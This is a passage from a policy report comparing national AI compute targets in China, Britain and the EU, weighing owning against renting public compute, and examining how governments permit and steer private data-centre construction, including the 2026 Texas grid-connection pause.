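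| EU data centres | capacity in 2025 | at least triple in five to seven years | Mostly private companies |
| EU AI gigafactories | none (2025) | up to five, with about 100,000 AI chips each | Public-private partnerships |

The British government is directly responsible only for the 420 exaflops. Some of that will be rented cloud capacity, and private partners may build and run some of the machines. By April 2026 the country had 22 of the 420 exaflops, according to the unofficial map *UK public-sector AI compute*. The 6 gigawatts is a looser commitment. The government called it a forecast, although RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030* (2025) calls it a target, and no minister has to answer for it if private companies build less. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so its successors will have to find most of the money.

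*信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), the industry ministry's five-year plan for information and communications, sets China a goal of 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030. Xinhua (2026) reported that the country had already reached 2,185 exaflops by the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. Meeting the goal from there takes growth of only about 40 percent a year. In the first half of 2026, capacity grew by about 37 percent, or about 595 exaflops. If it kept growing by that percentage every six months, China would reach the goal around the end of 2028, but if it grew by the same number of exaflops each time, China would not get there until late 2032. The ministry may expect percentage growth to slow, perhaps because of chip supply, or it may prefer a target that it is likely to meet.

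The plan also includes 3.8 trillion yuan of investment, which covers all information infrastructure, including mobile networks and fibre, as well as the 9,800 exaflops. It counts spending by telecoms operators and larger internet companies. The total for the previous five years was 3.7 trillion yuan, so the ministry expects AI compute to grow sixfold while total investment barely changes. At the exchange rate in the Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026), 3.8 trillion yuan is about $560 billion, less than the biggest American technology companies will spend on compute clusters in 2026 alone.

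China's planning commission separately estimates new investment in the computing network at about 4 trillion yuan over the same five years, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). This is more than the ministry's figure for all information infrastructure, which includes computing, so the commission's estimate must include investors or spending that the ministry leaves out.

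The EU goals in the table come from the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. Operators could triple data-centre capacity with buildings that contain no AI chips, and the EU's reporting scheme for data centres wouldn't show whether they had. The gigafactory goal is more precise. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s if the operators bought H100s, or 1.3 million if they bought GB200s.

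### Did China meet its 2025 target?

China's earlier target was more than 300 exaflops by 2025, of which 35 percent would be AI compute, according to a translation of the 2023 plan by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Data Center Dynamics' *China's national computing plan targets 300 exaflops of compute* (2023) gives a total of 197 exaflops for 2023 and notes that the ministry didn't disclose how it measured this. By mid-2024 the total was 230 exaflops. Tom's Hardware doubted in *China to boost its state-owned compute performance by 30% by 2025* (2024) that China could easily add the remaining 70 under American export controls. Chinese officials repeated the goal in an action plan in May 2025, as Wang (2025) reported in *不断壮大数字领域新质生产力*.

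Three months later a vice-minister announced that China's AI compute had reached 788 exaflops by June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). This figure can't be compared with the target of 300 exaflops for all computing, because the target appears to be in 32-bit operations, while the 788 fits the later series that Xinhua gives in 16-bit operations.

China probably met the target, since it needed to add only 30 percent to the 2024 total and its AI compute roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 alone. However, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives the official AI total for the end of 2025 in 16-bit operations, so that figure can't confirm that China met the target. Local plans make the old total even harder to reconstruct. For example, the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City sets target to take lead in computing power* (2023) gives the city's general compute in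 32-bit operations and lists its AI compute separately.

### Comparing 9,800 exaflops with 420

China's target for 2030 looks 23 times as big as Britain's (9,800 ÷ 420). This is wrong because the two countries count different operations.

China fairly clearly measures its national capacity at FP16. Gao reports 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 exaflops) at FP16 for the end of 2025, and the five-year plan uses the same figure as its starting point.

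The British roadmap defines an AI exaflops only as a number of calculations per second. The unit almost certainly counts 8-bit operations with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers in a regular pattern because they are zero, though the government doesn't confirm this. Nearly all of the 21 AI exaflops came from one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, so each chip accounts for about 3.9 petaflops. Each GH200 includes a processor much like an H100, which has an advertised 8-bit speed of 3.96 petaflops with sparsity and runs at half that speed without it. Multiplying 3.96 petaflops by 5,448 gives 21.6 exaflops.

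At 16 bits and without sparsity, an H100 does about 0.99 petaflops, a quarter of the advertised figure. Britain's 420 would then be about 105 in the Chinese unit, and China's target would be 93 times as big as Britain's.

Even this may be too high, because the Chinese figures don't show whether they include sparsity. If they do, the ratio is 47. China's official total for the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100s if it excludes sparsity and 0.8 million if it includes it. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China, which falls between the two and so doesn't show which is right.

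A bigger problem is that the Chinese target covers all AI compute in the country, public and private, while the British one covers only public research machines. According to the roadmap, these will be a small share of Britain's total. The 6-gigawatt forecast is closer to the Chinese target in scope. If the data centres in that forecast were filled with GB200s, they would have the computing capacity of about 6 million H100s, compared with 9.9 million for China's 9,800 exaflops.

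| Comparison for 2030 | China | Britain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published exaflops | 9,800 | 420 | 23 |
| 16-bit exaflops, if both include sparsity | 9,800 | 210 | 47 |
| 16-bit exaflops, if neither includes sparsity | 9,800 | 105 | 93 |
| All AI capacity, in millions of H100-equivalents | 9.9 | 6.1 | 1.6 |

The last row makes Britain's position look better than it is, because it assumes that companies will build everything the government thinks the country will need and fill it entirely with AI chips, whereas China already has more than a fifth of its target. But the row does show that the figure of 93 can't measure how far Britain is behind, because that figure compares a whole country with one public programme.

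Chinese officials don't fully agree on their own total either. The head of a national data institute put the country's AI compute at 2.4 million petaflops in June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), about 10 percent more than the ministry's figure for the same date. If neither country's figures include sparsity, the difference is about twice Britain's entire public target.

### How targets fail

The unit used in a target can lose its meaning before the deadline, as happened with China's target of 300 exaflops. Britain's target of 420 AI exaflops could easily have the same problem because the roadmap doesn't specify a number format. A future government could count new chips' performance at 4 bits and announce that it had met the target with far fewer chips. Stating the target in H100-equivalents, or at least naming the format, would prevent this.

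Old machines also have to be replaced. When the roadmap came out in July 2025, most of Britain's public research computers were within 18 months of the end of their lives. Isambard-AI will be about five years old in 2030. If machines last five years, keeping 420 AI exaflops running means replacing 84 exaflops every year, four times what the country had in 2025. At the plan's average price, this would cost about £210 million a year. The government promised regular replacement and multi-year funding, but the money has to come from the next spending review.

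China's experience shows that a country can build computing capacity and not use it. CAICT, a state research academy close to the ministry that sets the targets, found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that the use of AI computing centres varied widely. It said that centres built by local governments and state-backed platforms in particular needed to deliver more value.

One likely reason is the size of the centres. CAICT estimates that pre-training a large general model takes a cluster of around 10,000 chips, while centres with some hundreds of petaflops can handle fine-tuning, inference and small models. A hundred petaflops at 16-bit precision is about a hundred H100s. A province that builds such a centre adds to the national total, but developers can't pre-train the largest models there. China also had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, and a national average would hide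 the difference between these and the smaller centres.

The government is trying to make better use of the smaller centres by connecting them. An official plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for linking the public capacity of the leading computing companies by 2026 and most public computing nationwide by 2028. CGTN (2026) reported that a national platform for monitoring and dispatching work had connected 1.37 million petaflops, or 73 percent of the country's AI compute, by early 2026. This should help with inference, but it won't turn scattered small centres into a good training cluster. Even so, a country that raised its average use from 40 to 60 percent would gain as much computing work as if it had built 50 percent more chips. The new five-year plan calls for higher use of computing resources, but its table of main targets has no figure for it.

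Governments also cancel machines after announcing them. In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh for the country's first exascale supercomputer, which would reach an exaflops at the high precision that scientific simulations need. In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew the £800 million for it, along with £500 million for public AI computing, saying its predecessor had never budgeted for them. In June 2025 it committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In the roadmap, the government describes this machine as a replacement for ARCHER2 and doesn't promise exascale speed.

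Britain therefore lost about ten months, at a time when most of its public systems were nearing retirement. The episode is a good reason to discount targets without money in an approved budget. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "exascale", which usually refers to speed in 64-bit operations. One exaflops at that precision requires far more hardware than one of Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops, which are measured in lower-precision operations.

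Power may be the most serious constraint on the larger targets. To add 4 gigawatts by 2030, Britain would need roughly one 1-gigawatt site and six 500-megawatt sites. These are the sizes the government wants for its AI Growth Zones, the areas it has picked for large data centres. According to the roadmap, grid upgrades take years. It proposes exploring on-site generation and small nuclear reactors, though the reactors are unlikely to be ready by 2030. The public target is much easier to power, since 420 AI exaflops of GB200s would need only about 90 megawatts for the computing equipment.

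The amount of power China would need depends heavily on whose chips it can get. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 9,800 exaflops would need about 21 gigawatts for the computing equipment, if the figure doesn't include sparsity. With Nvidia's GB200s, it would need about 8 gigawatts. The five-year plan limits the total power of new large data centres to less than 1.2 times what the equipment uses, and calls for planning computing and electricity together. It doesn't give a figure in gigawatts, so grid planners would have to guess which chips the country will be using in 2030.

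## Building and sharing public capacity

To meet a capacity target itself, a government can buy or rent machines, help others pay for computing, or build a data centre with a company. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, call all of these "public compute" because public money gives particular groups access to computing. They wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and interviewed more than 20 officials and experts. Public machines provide only a small share of the world's AI compute, so their value depends a lot on who gets to use them.

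### Owning, renting, subsidising and sharing

| Option | Who controls the machine | Who loses if the chips age quickly | What the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | The government, or a university or laboratory it funds | The government | The full price at the start, then power, staff and repairs |
| Rent | A cloud provider | Mostly the provider, unless the contract is long | A fee for each hour, or for reserved capacity |
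| Subsidise users | A cloud provider, though users choose what to rent | The provider or the user | A share of users' bills, up to a fixed budget |
| Share ownership with a company | Depends on the contract | Both partners | Part of the price, sometimes as land or power |

Owning computing capacity gives a government the most control, but also leaves it with the consequences of choosing the wrong hardware. ARCHER2, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, has only general-purpose processors. Some of the people Davies and Vipra interviewed now think this was the wrong choice, because such processors are poor at AI. Good design can reduce this risk. The newer Isambard-AI is in a modular data centre whose equipment is easier to replace, and the US Department of Energy has moved its scientific software smoothly through several generations of hardware by keeping it portable.

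Subsidies are easy to stop and don't require officials to choose hardware, but they add no capacity that the state controls. Davies and Vipra's interviewees warned that some schemes end up subsidising deals between large domestic companies that want to train models and large foreign companies that sell chips.

In a partnership, whoever provides more of the funding tends to have more control. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time and other resources, combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies. Such contributions can take the form of cloud credits or donated hardware, so the government may get a larger programme without much control over the machines.

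### What 10,000 chips cost over four years

Spending on Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public AI supercomputers, gives an estimate of the price of owning AI chips. Its first stage cost £250 million and focused on two machines, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The £250 million therefore comes to about £38,600 per chip, or £386 million for 10,000 chips.

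Electricity is the next cost. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* reports that Isambard-AI's second phase has 5,280 chips in a 5-megawatt facility, or about 950 watts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips running at full power for four years would use about 332 gigawatt-hours, which would cost £66 million at an illustrative 20 pence per kilowatt-hour. If staff and repairs cost 5 percent of the purchase price each year, also an illustrative figure, they add £77 million over the four years. The total, including the purchase price, is about £530 million.

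The table uses an illustrative rental price of £3 per chip-hour. Cloud providers generally charge customers for what they use, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), so the cost of renting depends on how busy the chips are. It also depends on whether prices fall as newer chips come out, so the table includes a case where the price falls by a fifth each year.

| Share of hours in use | Own | Rent at a constant £3 | Rent at £3, falling by a fifth a year | Rental price at which both cost the same |
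|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £530m | £1,052m | £776m | £1.51 |
| 80% | £530m | £842m | £621m | £1.89 |
| 60% | £530m | £631m | £466m | £2.52 |
| 40% | £530m | £421m | £311m | £3.78 |

The last column is the most useful because officials can compare it with a real quote. Owning makes sense for chips that will be busy almost all the time. At 60 percent use, whether owning makes sense depends on how fast rental prices fall, which nobody knows when signing the contract. A provider that reserved 10,000 chips for one customer would probably also charge for idle hours, and the break-even rental price would then be £1.51 however busy the chips were.

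The estimate probably overstates the cost of owning. It treats everything as worthless after four years, although buildings and power connections last much longer, and it counts some costs twice if the £250 million already covered running the machines. The purchase price matters even more. The British plan to 2030 implies a price of about £2.5 million per added AI exaflop. At that price, computing equal to 10,000 H100s would cost £99 million. With the same electricity bill and the same 5 percent a year, owning would then cost £185 million, or 53 pence per chip-hour at full use. But this price assumes that future chips will be much cheaper, in which case rents would presumably fall too.

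Owners also have to wait for their systems to become fully operational. A minister told Parliament that neither Isambard-AI nor Dawn was fully operational in July 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If a chip with a useful life of four years sits unused in an unfinished building for one of them, its cost per year of use rises by a third.

### Programmes in Britain, the United States, Europe and India

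Britain mostly owns its public machines. The science and technology department, DSIT (2026), put the country's commitment to public compute at over £2 billion. This includes over £1 billion for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which is meant to reach 420 AI exaflops by 2030. In a small first upgrade, the government spent £36 million to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful by spring 2026, with £16 million from DSIT and £20 million from the national research funder, UKRI, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. The government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a machine called Zenith at Cambridge in place of Dawn.

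In June 2026 the prime minister announced £750 million for a much bigger AI supercomputer that will combine established chips with novel ones, according to *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. If the money comes out of the AIRR's £1 billion or so, most of the expansion now depends on this one project. The government had planned to open a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2027. EPCC (2026), the university centre that will host it, was still buying the system in autumn 2026 and expected to open it to users in early 2028.

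The United States has much larger public machines but spreads them across agencies. The Department of Energy's El Capitan alone has eight times as many AI chips as Isambard-AI. The department leads the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme to build supercomputers and a shared platform for AI, conventional supercomputing and quantum computing. Much of the work in early 2026 was preparation, according to FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up an institute to study cooling, grid connections and supply chains, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked companies how it should design and run an AI data centre.

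University researchers rely more on the NAIRR, whose $30 million in federal money would barely buy 600 chips at the British price, even at $1.30 to the pound. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a centre to expand researchers' access to computing (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*).

European countries share the cost of supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which had 32 member countries and three private partners when Davies and Vipra wrote. The EU pays half and the participating countries pay the other half. The EU's AI factories build on these machines and add support for start-ups and researchers. The planned gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips each, differ because private partners will provide much of the money and will want a return. Before construction starts, while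 it still has bargaining power, the EU will need to settle how much capacity it can reserve for public uses.

India had planned a single cluster of 10,000 chips with a private partner, but replaced this with a subsidy scheme worth 4,568 crore rupees, or about £417 million, over five years. (Davies and Vipra give £417,000, which is evidently a mistake.) At the British price, this would buy about 10,800 chips. If India instead paid 40 to 50 percent of users' costs, as some Chinese cities do with their computing vouchers, the same money would support £830 million to £1 billion of computing. But subsidies would leave India with no machines of its own. As of early 2025, the rules for joining the scheme also favoured large, established providers.

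### Chips for American intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the *New York Times*, citing current and former officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to get advanced AI chips for the intelligence agencies (reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). This is the largest public purchase on this list, but the US government hasn't officially confirmed it. Congress still had to approve the money. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other uses to get some computing capacity sooner. The White House declined to discuss the shortage and criticised the leaks.

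Part of the $9 billion would pay for data centres that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of power. Without these data centres, the CIA, the National Security Agency and others could not use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

The agencies had this problem even though they mostly rent. Their classified AI runs largely on Amazon's cloud, in data centres that are more secure than its commercial ones and physically separate from them. Amazon can't simply move the agencies' work to newer chips elsewhere, and new buildings would take a long time even if the money were available. Renting usually protects a customer from ageing chips because the provider keeps buying new hardware for its many other customers. A government that needs an isolated system loses most of that protection and has to plan almost as if it owned the machines.

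### Who gets access

The AIRR is free for British researchers, small companies and start-ups. Applicants choose between several routes, and all projects must take place in the UK. The Gateway route gives each project up to 10,000 chip-hours within three months, according to an archived copy of *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is equivalent to running four or five chips day and night for the whole period. Isambard-AI alone could support almost 1,200 such projects at once if it did nothing else.

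Small grants suit most applicants. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said most researchers and start-ups need a small group of chips for development work, often along with technical help. Large projects are much harder to fit in. All of Isambard-AI would take about four and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden order, if it ran at 40 percent of its advertised 8-bit speed of 21 exaflops. The time doubles to about nine months if the advertised speed counts sparsity, as it almost certainly does. Everyone else would have to wait, so an allocation panel would need a very good reason to approve even one project of that size. The government has promised more routes for larger projects.

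Other programmes divide their capacity by place or type of user. EuroHPC reserves half of its computing for researchers in the EU and lets member countries decide how to allocate the rest. Saudi Arabia requires start-ups to register in the country before they can get subsidised computing. When programmes set conditions on what users do afterwards, they most often require them to publish their results openly or adopt particular licences. Few ask for a share of profits.

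Checking how recipients use public computing gets less attention than choosing the recipients. India's scheme includes government oversight to stop companies from misusing or reselling subsidised compute. In Britain, London Economics has evaluated the AIRR's set-up and first period of operation, and the government published the findings in November 2026, Salmon reports. Such an evaluation can show whether a programme is working, but to catch misuse, auditors would need to compare each project's application with its computing logs.

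### American federal data centres and the lapsed law

The US government also has to manage the ordinary data centres that its agencies run. After 2014, Congress mostly wanted agencies to close and combine them. According to the *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office, that policy had already produced large savings, so Congress let it expire and in 2023 passed a law focused on standards for cybersecurity, resilience and availability. To implement the law, OMB set requirements for agencies, including that any agency planning a new data centre or a major upgrade arrange an assessment by certified energy-efficiency specialists, according to Gizmodo's *US government reportedly allowing federal data center rules to expire*.

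In November 2026 GAO published *Federal Data Centers*, an audit of the 24 largest agencies, 21 of which had data centres. None had fully met all five requirements GAO examined.

| Requirement | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make key decisions at agency level | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Monitor operations with automated tools | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Consider energy and water use in decisions | 0 | 5 | 0 |
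| Meet availability requirements | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Meet information and physical security requirements | 4 | 17 | 0 |

The energy and water requirement applied only to the five agencies with new data centres. "Partly met" covers everything from missing one detail to doing very little, so the table can't show how insecure or unreliable the data centres are, but it does show that agencies' own reports need checking. The official compliance figures came directly from the agencies, according to the CIO Council's *FDCEA Compliance Report*. When GAO asked for documents, they didn't always support the agencies' claims. For example, nine agencies said they used automated monitoring tools but couldn't fully show it.

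The 2023 law and OMB's requirements both expired at the end of September 2026, as the CIO Council's *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* had said they would. GAO recommended that Congress renew the law or replace it with one that accounts for AI's growing demands. A replacement could easily require a count of each agency's AI chips and a measure of their use, which none of the five requirements calls for. Without those figures, an agency can't compare owning with renting as described above, because the answer depends so much on use.

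### The case for public capacity

The best-established reason for public capacity is that it supports research that companies have little incentive to fund. Cambridge's machine has supported more than 350 projects, including work on personalised cancer vaccines, according to Government Technology's *£36 million for Cambridge supercomputer*. That count doesn't show how many would have run on other computers without it. Davies and Vipra argue that universities without enough compute are shut out of much advanced AI research and lose talented people to industry, which also leaves fewer outside experts to assess companies' models.

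Independent safety testing is a particularly good use of public machines, because testers who rely on a company for computing may worry about losing it if they publish something unwelcome. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million of computing over five years to study the safety of AI agents, according to UA.News' *Nvidia to provide $250 million in resources for AI safety in Britain* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Some of it will go to Imperial College London and to laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. This help is valuable, and nothing suggests that Nvidia will interfere, but Nvidia sells chips to the companies that build such agents and can decide in five years whether to continue. Many safety tests run a finished model rather than train one, so a public machine much smaller than the leading companies' clusters could do a lot of this work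 if developers give testers access to their models.

Governments also need computing capacity for secret work they can't send to an ordinary cloud. The shortage at the American intelligence agencies suggests that governments need to pay for this capacity well before they want to use it.

### Does public money entrench the biggest suppliers?

Davies and Vipra's main objection is that private companies may capture most of the benefit of public compute. Suppliers gain because a few companies dominate the market for AI hardware, and governments that buy machines only for AI have fewer possible sellers and less bargaining power. Users can also gain at public expense if they train a model on a public machine and keep all the profits.

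The objection about suppliers is clearly right about where the money goes, since Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE are all partners in the AIRR. But the amounts are too small to entrench these companies much further. Britain plans to spend about £2 billion on public compute by 2030, a tiny fraction of what the biggest American technology companies will spend on clusters in 2026 alone. Purchases this small also won't create a rival to Nvidia by themselves. Davies and Vipra accept that moving chip production home is close to impossible for most countries in the short to medium term.

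They propose five remedies. The first is to protect decisions from lobbying through independent advisory bodies, public criteria for funding and waiting periods before officials can join the companies they dealt with. Second, governments should use procurement to help new suppliers, for example by reserving part of a public facility for testing their hardware. Users could be required to publish their findings and share the models they train, while remaining free to build commercial products. Smaller organisations should get training, technical support and help with data, so that the free computing doesn't all go to people who already know how to use it. Finally, competition authorities should act against dominant companies directly, for instance by requiring fair access to CUDA, the Nvidia software that much AI work depends on.

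Britain is already trying the procurement remedy. Its Scaling Inference Lab lets start-ups connect new technology to full AI systems and compare it with commercial products. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, has committed £50 million and the government has added more than £20 million, according to Kao Data (2026), the company whose data centre will house the lab. At least five clusters should be running by early 2027. Most of the chips that Kao Data lists come from Nvidia and the rest from AMD, so the programme is starting by buying from established suppliers. Its benefit to start-ups will depend on whether anyone buys their products after the tests. The first large order could be for the £750 million supercomputer, which is planned to combine established and novel hardware.

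Conditions on users are cheaper, and a government can impose them without anyone else's agreement. However, a start-up that has to share its model may prefer to rent from a private cloud. A sensible compromise would be to ask little of a project that uses a few chips for three months and much more of one that wants a large part of a national machine.

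## Steering private data-centre construction

Private companies build and own most AI compute, so a government that wants more or less of it has to influence what they build. A data centre needs land, environmental permits, a grid connection and affordable electricity, and its builder usually asks for tax relief. In the United States, cities and counties control most land use. States issue most environmental permits and regulate what customers pay for electricity, while federal agencies control federal land and interstate power lines.

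### One project from site to operation

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was built unusually fast. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that it got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The 147-megawatt first phase was running after thirteen months by one of their figures, and about sixteen months after construction began by another. Oracle, which runs the campus for OpenAI, told investors in September 2026 that it had six of the eight buildings. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two came online around 1 November.

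A government can intervene at every stage of a project like this.

| Stage | Speed it up | Shape it | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Offer public land, or sites with planning already done, as France does | Favour areas with spare grid capacity | Ban data centres through local zoning |
| Environmental permits | Handle several permits at once, as Finland does | Limit emissions, noise or water use | Suspend permits, as New York did |
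| Grid connection | Move selected projects up the queue | Make the builder pay for upgrades | Refuse to connect the site |
| Finance | Give tax relief | Attach conditions to it | Withdraw it, though this rarely stops a profitable project |
| Switching on | Approve each building as it is finished | Require the site to cut its use in emergencies | Withhold approval, as Texas did |

A refusal hurts the builder more the later it comes. Chips and other IT equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of a data centre's cost, and they usually arrive near the end of construction. A company that is refused a site has lost little and can look elsewhere, but one that is refused after installing its chips loses money every day they sit idle. Late refusals therefore give a government a lot of bargaining power, but they also make companies wary of building there again.

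Builders can partly avoid the grid by generating power on site, or "behind the meter", usually with gas. In Epoch AI's sample of American projects, those powered mainly on site took an average of 13 months to start operating, compared with 25 for those relying on the grid. Builders expect to use some on-site power at about 30 percent of planned US data centres. On-site gas costs more and pollutes the surrounding area, so most operators treat it as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready. Because builders have this option, a government can't control construction through grid connections alone. It also needs to control air permits, and even those don't always work. xAI ran turbines at its first Memphis data centre before it had formal permits.

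### Federal permits, land and connection rules

The Trump administration has mostly tried to speed up construction. Executive Order 14318, signed in July 2025, covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with the power lines and other equipment that serve them. It tells agencies to exempt suitable projects from long environmental reviews, simplify permits under the clean air and water laws, and offer sites on federal land. But it can't replace state and local approvals, and connecting a site on federal land to a power line may still take years.

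The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to write standard rules for connecting customers above 20 megawatts. Under his proposal, such customers would pay for all the grid upgrades they need. Their connection requests could be studied faster if they agreed to reduce consumption on request or provided their own generation. States have traditionally decided how customers connect, so such rules are likely to cause a dispute over who has the authority. They would also have little effect on most of Texas, whose main grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

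### What a delay costs

To find out which levers matter most, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They totalled each site's cash flows over twelve years, including construction, chips, power, staff and taxes. They then added a final value for the business of eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and discounted future amounts by about 6 percent a year after inflation. They assumed that the site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. They also assumed that customers initially pay $10 per chip-hour and that the chips are busy 70 percent of the time.

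These assumptions imply initial revenue of about $191 million a month. Overheads add 15 percent to the power used by computing equipment, so a 100-megawatt site has 87 megawatts for that equipment. If 90 percent of that goes to AI servers at 2,090 watts per chip, the site has about 37,000 chips, each earning about $5,100 a month.

The time to first operation is the average of two cases, one in which the builder starts with on-site gas and one in which it waits for grid power. In the United States these take 18 and 30 months, an average of 24. The average is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

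| Change to a US site worth about $10 billion | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment ("bonus depreciation") | $61 million |

Typical state tax incentives are worth about as much to a builder as opening six months sooner. Helping a project open sooner usually costs the public budget much less. Texas already gives data-centre developers about $1 billion a year in tax breaks and could lose $3.2 billion in sales tax over the next two years, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. But faster reviews can miss environmental damage, and moving one project up a queue delays the projects it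 passes.

The cost of delay depends heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of 6 percent, receiving $10 billion a year later reduces its value by 5.7 percent, almost exactly the loss in the model. In the model, a delayed data centre therefore seems to earn roughly the same money a year later. The estimated loss is probably too low for a company racing to train a better AI model than its rivals, and too high if demand for AI turns out weaker than expected.

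The ranking of countries is less reliable than the ranking of levers. The UAE comes first and the United States second, 3.5 percent behind. That gap is smaller than the 8.5 percent a site would gain in value from a 5 percent increase in revenue. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, and a long war in the Gulf would drop the UAE to sixth. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy have moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates of building times outside the United States. Their estimate for India's grid, for example, relies mainly on two projects.

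The study's building times also leave out early site selection, planning and land permits, which are hard to compare across countries. The study is therefore better evidence for fixing grid connections than for relaxing planning rules. Waits for a grid connection can reach seven years in Northern Virginia and Germany and ten in the Netherlands.

### British growth zones and Chinese approval

Britain's AI Growth Zones offer builders easier planning approval and priority for grid connections, RCR Wireless reports. If the Carnegie model is right, grid priority is the most valuable part of the offer, since new British data centres typically wait five to seven years for a connection. The wait is about three years in Scotland, which gives a zone there an advantage. Priority doesn't lower electricity prices, though, and British industrial users pay about three times as much as American ones.

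China has more than enough power and land for all the chips it can plausibly make, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. They say the state can override local opposition and speed up permits, but they don't estimate how long construction takes there. National policy directs large sites to eight hub regions, and big projects must pass an energy review before construction. China therefore uses approval mainly to decide where data centres go and how efficiently they use power, while Britain is still trying to get power to builders. Fast approval also risks overbuilding, as China's underused local computing centres show.

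### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit that covered every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. Developers had to disclose who owned each project, what tax breaks it received, how much power and water it would use, and how it would limit noise and traffic. The state at first expected to audit up to 300 projects, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026).

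National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes two pauses in Texas. In the first, the grid operator, ERCOT, immediately suspended Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. Sites that relied only on their own generators could probably avoid this pause, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). In the second, Governor Abbott told the state's environmental agency on 21 September to halt permits for data centres.

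The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, and one of the first went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. But as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, so a builder could have a permit and still lack a grid connection. Abbott had just lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She takes office on 19 January 2027.

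BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centres and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That upper figure is about $30 million per 100 megawatts, a sixth of the Carnegie model's estimate for a three-month delay. The two estimates may count different costs, and many of these projects were probably not close to opening.

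### How much of the 474 gigawatts is real?

Connection requests in Texas total 474 gigawatts, 5.2 times the grid's record peak demand of 91.089 gigawatts, set on 22 July, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

Duplicate applications account for some of the capacity in grid-connection queues. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt data centre and applies in three places to see which can connect it first. The queue grows by 1,500 megawatts, although the company will build at most 500. Other developers apply without land, money or a customer, hoping to find them later.

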